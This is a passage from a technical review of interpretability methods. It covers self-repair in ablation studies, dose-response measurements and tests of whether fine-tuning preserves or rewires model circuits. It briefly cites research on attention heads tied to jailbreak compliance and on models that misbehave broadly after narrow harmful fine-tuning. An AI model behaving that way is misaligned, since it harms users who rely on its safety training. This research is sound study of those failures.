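Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so amplification alone hides more than half of the head's effect. If fine-tuning then raises the logit to 20 through other components and leaves the ratio at 1.02, the change becomes $0.40 - 0.51 = -0.11$. The head now seems about half as important, although neither the head nor any component's response to its removal has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

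Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons in the last MLP layer that partly cancel a head's output, and cancel less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

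### Recruited by damage, or there all along?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that become active when other components are damaged. They measure the effect of removing each candidate head with and without the name movers in place, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score based on the intact model reached 0.665. Holding the backups at their original outputs after removing the name movers eliminated a further 0.57 of the logit difference, so the backups do carry out the repair.

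Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the missing signal. On their account, the ablation only changes what these components respond to and doesn't recruit new ones.

A single ablation can't separate the two accounts. Suppose a component adds $x$ to the logit. A later unit might subtract $0.7x$ whenever $x$ is present, or it might add $0.7x$ only when $x$ is missing. In both cases the direct effect is $x$ and the total effect is $0.3x$. To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the signal gradually.

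Ahmad and colleagues did this with statements that a model must judge true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the asserted fact. In each of four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found a core of one or two neurons that accounts for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

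If a core neuron has the value $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For later units, the researchers measured how much of the verdict margin each one supplied at a given dose. They did so by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

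$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and the gain $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. One Mistral neuron has a constant of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. It works against the right verdict by about 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and by almost nothing when the core takes the partner's value. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but comparing the model only before and after the intervention would make it appear to compensate for the damage.

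Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which units to test, selecting those whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Of the 81 such units that the core could affect, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative for 52 units, which partly offset the core, and positive for 16, which passed its signal on. The researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where they explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these points even better. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, but the results don't show that a line describes it better than other gentle curves. The response levels off beyond −1.

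They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative gains, and five of those seven were backups. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The tenth head had a curved response, which straightened once the researchers added another head to the core. The strongest gain was −0.89, in a head that lowers the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. The strongest gain among the backups was −0.13.

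These results weaken the case for recruitment in the circuit where the idea began. Gong and colleagues measured a contribution of 0.57 from the backups before any damage, so the backups were never fully dormant. A steady negative gain would make that contribution rise as the name movers weaken. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out units that stay inactive until the signal is gone. Their evidence covers two tasks with one-word answers and, on the true–false task, only units whose outputs are easy to read. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they note that swapping a value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting it does. Their law therefore describes some later units well but doesn't replace everything Rushing and Nanda found.

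### An unchanged component that seems to fade

We can use the law to illustrate the problem for checkpoint comparisons with an invented example. A component contributes 2.0 to the logit difference in the base model and in fine-tuned model A, and 3.0 in fine-tuned model B. One later unit responds to the component's signal. Removing the signal lowers its dose from 1 to 0, so the later unit's contribution changes by $-\gamma$.

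| | Base | Fine-tuned A | Fine-tuned B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component's contribution | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Later unit's gain | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Loss when the signal is removed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In an ablation study, the component would appear to have lost two thirds of its importance in A, where it hasn't changed, and to have stayed the same in B, where it has grown by half. The ablation results correctly predict what removing the component does, but they are wrong about how the component itself changed.

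The gains can differ between checkpoints even if the later unit hasn't changed, because a dose of 1 means each checkpoint's own signal. If B's component wrote a 50% stronger signal and the later unit's weights stayed the same, the gain would go from −0.5 to −0.75. Dividing the gain by the component's contribution corrects for this. By that measure, the later unit cancels 25% of the signal in the base model, 75% in A and 50% in B.

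Models of different sizes show the same pattern. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. They removed about the same direct contribution from each model, then repeated the ablation while holding both the backup heads that responded most and the heads that normally suppress the predicted name at their original outputs.

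| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with the responding heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In a plain ablation, these heads look useless in the small model, where removing them slightly helps, and important in the large one, even though their direct contributions are nearly equal. One reason the ablation results differ is that the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so suppression can fall further in the small model when the signal weakens. The amount of suppression also changed during pretraining in the models that Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues followed, so there is no reason to assume that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

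Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair seldom changes which components a circuit search selects, because a few components matter much more than the rest. This is reassuring when comparing the lists of heads found in two checkpoints, but not when comparing the size of a head's effect in each.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report direct effects, which exclude self-repair by definition. They work best for heads that write directly to the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the same may be true of heads that act through other heads, such as the Position Transmitters in the boxes task. Direct effects can also overstate a head's contribution, since a later MLP may always cancel part of what the head writes.

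Freezing later components at their original outputs keeps them from compensating. If all of them and the normalisation are frozen, only the direct effect is left. Freezing only the components that respond keeps the other indirect routes, but the result then depends on which components the researcher chooses. In Pythia-2.8B, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.89 with the responding heads frozen, and the logit difference fell by 1.77, about twice the amount removed. Freezing those heads had prevented helpful adjustments, while harmful ones elsewhere continued. The method also combines activations from an intact run and a damaged one, a mixture the model may never normally produce. Freezing the normalisation alone is less drastic, and Rushing and Nanda suggest it along with path patching and avoiding zero ablation.

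A third option is to remove a component together with its backups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. Joint removal is particularly important for induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the top five destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability to continue repeated sequences, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from GPT-2 large, where five heads would look almost irrelevant. But the study identified a wider group of 184 of that model's 720 heads, and it is hard to find a fair control for groups this large. In another model, removing a control set from the same layers destroyed 90.5% of the ability, but the set shared 222 heads with the group. When comparing two checkpoints, the researcher should take the backups found in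 either one and remove them from both. Otherwise the comparison will partly reflect how well each search for backups worked.

Testing several doses gives the most information where the task has natural pairs of prompts. It also avoids a problem with standard ablations, which can be stronger in one checkpoint than in the other. By Ahmad and colleagues' formula, replacing a neuron's activation with the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

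$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of $2(3 - 0)/(-4) = -1.5$, which goes further than a full swap. On the false statement, the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the signal. If fine-tuning adds 2 to the neuron on every prompt, the values become 7 and 3. The difference between them is unchanged, but the doses are now −2.5 and +2.5. The same ablation is much stronger because of a constant shift that carries no information about the statement. Mean ablation avoids this effect when each checkpoint uses its own average, but still gives very large doses to pairs whose two activations are close together.

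Scaling a head down doesn't always show what removing it would do. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested heads that affect whether a model complies with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. Scaling the heads down had weak and inconsistent effects, while removing them had a much larger one. The paper measured how often the model complied, so the logits may have moved steadily without changing many answers. Either way, the researcher needs to test full removal as well as partial reductions.

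Matched random heads control for general damage but don't correct for self-repair. The random sets in *Rewired or Gated?* help show that the chosen heads mattered in each model, but not whether self-repair masked more of the heads' effect in the tuned models. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to check that a response is specific to one circuit. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an AUC of only 0.40 for finding the backup heads.

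For a late head, reporting the direct and total effects side by side is usually enough to catch the error. If both shrink by a similar proportion, fine-tuning has weakened the head's contribution. If only the total effect shrinks, the change is in how the rest of the model responds. A supporter of the component view could still count that as a change to the circuit, but in different components.

### How fine-tuning changes self-repair

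No study appears to measure how fine-tuning changes self-repair. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where Ahmad and colleagues ran the same experiment on the base versions of their four models. The main units that responded in the tuned models also responded in the base ones, so tuning didn't create the response. But its relative size differed: the selected units restored 11–13% of the lost margin in the base Gemma model and 6–9% in the tuned one, compared with 22–27% and 9–10% for Qwen, and 24–25% and 8–11% for Mistral.

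If all self-repair followed this pattern, an unchanged head would look more important after tuning, the opposite of the error in model A. But this depends on whether importance is measured in logits or relative to the model's whole margin. The swing from Qwen's strongest unit grew by a fifth, from 12.1 logits in the base model to 14.5 in the tuned one, while the whole margin tripled. The experiment also covers only a few units, which the researchers had identified in the tuned models, and it used doses as extreme as −7, far outside the range where their law holds.

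In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found that fine-tuning can change how well a model recovers from damaged inputs. They trained a small transformer to continue number sequences, then fine-tuned it on sequences with some numbers corrupted. This raised the corruption level at which it still got half the answers right from 40% to 90%. They treat recovery from damaged inputs as related to, but distinct from, recovery from missing components. A model could become better at ignoring bad input without becoming better at compensating for a missing attention head.

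A direct test could combine the methods of Ahmad and colleagues with those of Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues. The researcher would take a base model, its fine-tuned version and, as a control, a copy of the base model trained on ordinary text for as many steps as the fine-tuned version. All three would get the same pairs of prompts, limited to those that all three answer correctly. The researcher would use half of the prompts to choose the heads and their likely backups, and the other half to measure them. In each model, the researcher would weaken the same heads in steps until their direct contribution had fallen by the same amount, such as 0.5 logits.

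At each step, the accounting from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* splits the fall in the logit difference exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall that reaches the output, $D$ the direct contribution removed, $R$ the suppression released, $B$ the net response of all other components, and $N$ the effect of the final normalisation. If $H/D$ is the same in the base and fine-tuned models, within the variation between prompt samples and repeated fine-tuning runs, ablations give a fair comparison of those heads. If it differs, the repair terms $R$, $B$ and $N$ show where the difference comes from. The steps would also test the two accounts of self-repair, since the response should be steady if repair comes from a standing gain and start late if it comes from a dormant backup. Copying the base model's weights for the responding units into the fine-tuned model would show whether fine-tuning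 changed those units or only the signals that reach them.

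## Whether the tests can tell a changed circuit from a preserved one

A comparison can use suitable prompts, allow for noise and correct for self-repair, and still find a shared circuit in almost every pair of models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher mention the extreme case of a search that returns the same edges for every task, which would get a perfect score for stability. Such a search would also show every circuit as preserved after fine-tuning.

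The value of a "same circuit" result therefore depends on how often the test gives that result when the circuits differ. Suppose a test finds the same circuit in 95% of pairs that share one, but also in 80% of pairs that don't. Someone who thought beforehand that sharing was as likely as not should then put its probability at

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} = 0.54$$

which is hardly more than before. If only 10% of the changed pairs passed the test, the same result would raise the probability to 0.90. Researchers can measure that second rate only on positive controls, which here are pairs of models whose circuits they already know to differ.

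The study of knowledge conflicts provides a rough check of whether head overlap changes when behaviour does. With short false sentences, the models followed the prompt 41–50 percentage points less often after tuning. Pandere and colleagues also put the same falsehoods into longer passages with invented evidence, where the drop was only 0.5–12 points. Yet the average overlap between the top ten heads was almost the same for the short sentences (0.77) as for the passages (0.78). With the top 20 heads it was 0.68 and 0.80, a modest difference in the expected direction. The top-ten result would be expected if tuning only changed how strongly the same heads act, but an insensitive test would also produce it.

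### The arithmetic study

Several of the studies that Gupta and colleagues list in October 2026 report that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. One attributes better use of the prompt's context to mechanisms the model had before fine-tuning, and another finds that preference training bypasses an existing ability without removing it. The main opposing result comes from *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, by Xu Wang, Yan Hu and colleagues (2025), which argues that the entity-tracking study and similar work found old circuits intact because the base models could already do the tasks.

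Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore chose five kinds of mathematical task: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. Pythia-1.4B got 10–47% of the answers right before fine-tuning and 70–99% after fine-tuning with a rank-32 LoRA. They also fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, but compared the three models only on addition and subtraction.

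Wang, Hu and colleagues scored every edge with EAP-IG on held-out problems at the start of training and at ten later checkpoints, and kept the top 5%. The resulting circuits had a faithfulness above 70% on every task, even before fine-tuning. They counted the nodes and edges that changed between each checkpoint and the next, averaged the counts, and divided each average by the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit. This change rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Edges also had a higher change rate than nodes in the two other models, with full fine-tuning, and with two other methods that train few weights. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by changing the connections between nodes.

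### Why edges should turn over faster

The study defines a circuit by its retained edges and gives no separate rule for nodes. A node presumably stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If each edge survives with probability $q$, independently of the others, a node with $k$ edges survives with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.5$, a node with one edge survives half the time, a node with two edges 75% of the time, and a node with five edges 97% of the time. Random turnover can therefore remove half the edges but hardly any nodes. Under these assumptions, the expected loss rate for nodes cannot exceed the rate for edges, so finding that edges change more than nodes is weak evidence of rewiring.

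The size of the ratio is more informative. Pythia-1.4B has 408 heads and MLPs and about 231,000 edges, counted in the way that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small. The top 5% is about 11,600 edges, and since each edge connects two nodes, the average node has more than 50. If every node had about that many and the edges came and went independently, almost no node would leave the circuit, and the ratio would be far higher than three. So either the nodes that change have only one or two edges, or a node's edges tend to enter and leave together, as they might when its output becomes stronger or weaker. In the second case, the change is in the node as much as in its connections.

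The change rate also doesn't measure the difference between the base model and the final one. An edge that leaves the circuit at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though it belongs to both the first and the last circuit. Training caused at least some of the changes, since they became fewer as it went on and the method with the fewest trainable weights produced the lowest rates. But small weight changes can push an edge across the 5% cut-off without altering its role. The same search can also pick different edges in an unchanged model. Across 330 analyses of GPT-2 small with varied settings, Méloux and colleagues found 464 edges in at least one circuit but only seven in more than 80% of the circuits.

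A similar drift near the cut-off may explain some of the edge differences in the study of knowledge conflicts. The two versions' top-50 lists together contain 62 to 72 distinct edges, depending on the model family. Tuning changed how these edges ranked but rarely reversed their effects, which have the same sign in both versions for all but one edge in Llama, five in Gemma and seven in Qwen.

Wang, Hu and colleagues have one piece of evidence that edge changes identify something useful. When they gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers where edges changed most, accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% with five random layers. For addition and subtraction up to 300, the figures were 82.7% and 77.5%. However, the changed edges are mostly in the middle layers, where extra capacity might help anyway. The layers chosen by edge changes also had a higher learning rate on several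 tasks, and the listed settings don't cover the random control. A stricter control would choose layers by the edges that differ between two searches of the same checkpoint.

### What a circuit means in a model that fails

A circuit found in a model that gets 10% of sums right may not be a circuit for addition. To check that such circuits are real, Wang, Hu and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and searched for the circuit again. Robustness, their term for the edge overlap between the new circuit and the original, was much higher in the pretrained model than in a model with random weights.

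*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why comparisons with random models are necessary. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. But the paper also calls the comparison with random models a low bar. Passing it shows only that the edges reflect something Pythia learned in pretraining, which could be how to recognise a plus sign or that the answer should be a number.

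High faithfulness also can't show whether fine-tuning changed or preserved a circuit, because it only compares the circuit with the model it came from. A circuit can score perfectly by reproducing the base model's wrong answers. The corrupted prompts for addition and subtraction changed the operation, so the search tends to select edges that respond to the operation. A model that could distinguish plus from minus but couldn't add would still have such edges. If fine-tuning then taught it to add, the search would find new edges, and one could describe the result as either a rewired circuit or a new circuit that uses the old one's output.

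The two studies may therefore not conflict. Llama could already do the boxes task fairly well before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues tested Llama's heads in the fine-tuned models but didn't measure edge overlap, while Wang, Hu and colleagues measured edge changes but didn't run the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned one. Both groups found that most nodes remained and some were added.

The arithmetic tasks could help test whether the base model's ability explains the difference. Pythia got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, but 9.9% with numbers up to 500. If circuits survive where the base model is already competent, edge changes beyond the noise floor should increase with the range of numbers. A fair test would need equal amounts of training, since the model was trained for two passes through the data on the smallest range and four on the others.

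### Models with a known algorithm

A more direct way to test a method is to start with a model whose algorithm is known. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, to build a model that counts the letter *a* in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some training sets the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could keep counting *a* and add a constant, while other training sets did not allow this shortcut.

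In the original model, every position attends to *a*. This was still true after fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates. The attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was higher and there was no shortcut. Because this test can detect a change, finding no change elsewhere is stronger evidence that the circuit was preserved. But the result has to be read alongside accuracy, because an unchanged pattern at the lower rate may mean that the model hadn't learned the new task. When the starting model had learned to count from data and had rarely practised on *b*, only the higher rate taught it to count *b* without the shortcut.

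In other tests of these models, Jain and colleagues found that when a model had learned the shortcut at the lower learning rate, removing 5–15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. They call such a small change on top of an old ability a wrapper. Probes could still recover the count of *a* from most models, but did worse on those trained at the higher rate when *b* had been rare.

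They also took small models that write children's stories, trained them to stop writing plot twists, and measured how quickly the models relearned. The baseline was a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. With one training method, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same as in the control.

| Steps of training to write twists | Twists trained out, two learning rates | Never saw twists |
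|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The models looked identical at first, but those that had once learned to write twists relearned the skill faster. The difference had disappeared after 3,000 steps, so a test with longer retraining would have missed it. Nearly all the paper's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. Fast relearning shows that the old ability is easy to recover, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was using it.

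The two-rule experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which covered six models, is the closest thing to a positive control for circuit comparison. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. Ablations had already confirmed a difference, and edge comparisons and transfer tests both detected it.

If the six models count as independent trials, six successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that misses up to 39% of such differences. Fine-tuning may also make subtler changes than switching from copying to a memorised list. For its main experiment, on word copying, the paper reports that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Smaller advantages could go unnoticed. A claim that two checkpoints share a circuit should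 include a detection limit like this.

### From left-to-right generation to diffusion

Some kinds of further training change how a model generates text, so we would expect them to cause larger internal changes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two left-to-right models with the masked diffusion models that other researchers trained from them. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over one or more steps, using the text on both sides. The pairs were Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and Llama-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA.

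Kong and colleagues used four tasks: the name task, giving a later year than the one in the prompt, filling in a missing phrase, and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For each task, they used 500 prompts that both models in a pair solved, and kept each model's top 1,000 edges by EAP-IG score. They also compared the 100 components with the highest total scores and calculated the circuit's average layer, weighted by score.

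| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Component overlap | Average layer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 0.105 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Name task | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 0.124 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 0.515 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 0.117 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 0.093 | 16.5, 4.8 |
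| Countdown | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 0.081 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 0.429 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 0.124 | 13.1, 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training largely keeps the old pathways for the first two tasks but reorganises the model for the other two, which depend on the whole sequence. Edge overlap can fall almost to zero, as it does on Countdown, where an overlap of 0.008 means that about 16 of the 1,000 edges are shared, compared with about one for random sets.

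The overlaps don't support the proposed division of tasks very well. In the Qwen pair, both edges and nodes overlap more for the missing-phrase task, which was supposedly reorganised, than for the name task. The name task in that pair also has a lower overlap for nodes than for edges, so edges don't always change more than nodes when researchers select the nodes by a separate score.

The paper's bootstrap intervals show how much the overlap between two models varies with the prompts (0.005 to 0.012 for Countdown in the Qwen pair), but not how much Qwen's circuit would overlap with itself on different prompts. Other settings also affect the overlap. A different corruption gave 0.39 on the name task, and using four diffusion steps instead of two lowered the overlap on the later-year task from 0.29 to 0.17.

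The move to earlier layers fits the division better, and its direction is more stable, though its size is less certain. For the missing phrase in the Qwen pair, the main result is a ten-layer shift with three diffusion steps, but a separate check found only a three-layer shift with two or four steps. The number of steps alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Ablations provide some further support. On the name task, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing selected early components from the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. The first result shows that the shared edges matter, and the second shows that the early layers matter. Confirming that the early layers became more important would also require removing the same components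 from the original left-to-right model.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

The comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning used a learned mask to choose the heads. The two new circuits kept 52% and 68% of the original heads, six and 17 points above chance. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also followed the training over two epochs, and there the final figures were both higher, at 59.0% and 72.5%, but a gap remained.

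Because reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, the 16-point gap means that at least about 48 heads either left the circuit and came back, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest, or were in the supervised model's circuit all along and the search missed them. Repeating the search on the supervised model with a new random seed would help decide between these explanations.

Sheng and Fu tested a change after reinforcement learning more directly. Some of their proof problems combine several simpler rules. The models that improved most on these combined problems were those whose circuits for them included the most components from outside the circuits for the simple rules. In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, removing these additional components lowered accuracy on the combined problems from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the problem, but left accuracy on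 the simple rules above 99%. The additional components therefore matter for combining rules, however much the component lists overlap.

### An experiment that could settle the conflict

To settle the conflict between the entity-tracking and arithmetic studies, researchers would have to apply both studies' tests to the same task and pair of models. Pythia-1.4B before and after training on addition would be a reasonable choice. Researchers would also need two kinds of control, one in which the circuit hasn't changed and one in which it has.

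One possible unchanged control is to search the base model twice on separate sets of prompts. Another is to train a copy on ordinary text for the same number of steps, which would show how much the edges move when a model learns nothing about addition. Senthil Kumar used a related control to show that training made circuits smaller. Running the same search with the weights frozen gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4, so the search procedure alone couldn't explain the reduction.

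A control is useful only if it could have given a different result. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models that misbehave broadly after narrow harmful training. Three of the five most important heads were the same in all three models, and restoring the base model's contributions from each model's selected heads reduced the misbehaviour more than random replacements in the same layers. In a model fine-tuned on harmless medical text, replacing the five heads from the medical model barely changed the preference score (from −0.151 to −0.147 on ten pairs of answers). But the harmless model probably had little misbehaviour to remove, so the replacement would have had little effect whichever heads that model used. A model that misbehaves through different heads would be a better control.

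For addition, researchers could create a control with a changed circuit by training another copy of the base model with the base circuit's most important heads switched off. The copy would have to learn addition through other components. After training, they would switch the heads back on and use exact ablation to check that the copy didn't depend on them. If a test still found the base model's circuit in this copy, finding it in the ordinary fine-tuned model would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had preserved it.

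Each test would then have to separate the changed copies from the unchanged ones before researchers used it on the disputed pair. These tests would include measuring node and edge overlap, running the base circuit in the fine-tuned model, moving activations, swapping the carry, and copying weights. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* already applies part of this standard by comparing failed transfers between prompt variants with the variation from resampled prompts.

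If the edges of the base and fine-tuned models differ no more than those of two unchanged copies, the difference is not evidence of rewiring. If they differ more but the base model's circuit still accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, the entity-tracking study's conclusion holds for addition despite the new edges. The arithmetic study's claim of rewiring would be right if the base circuit failed in the fine-tuned model but worked in the unchanged copies, and exact patching confirmed that the new edges had taken over its function.
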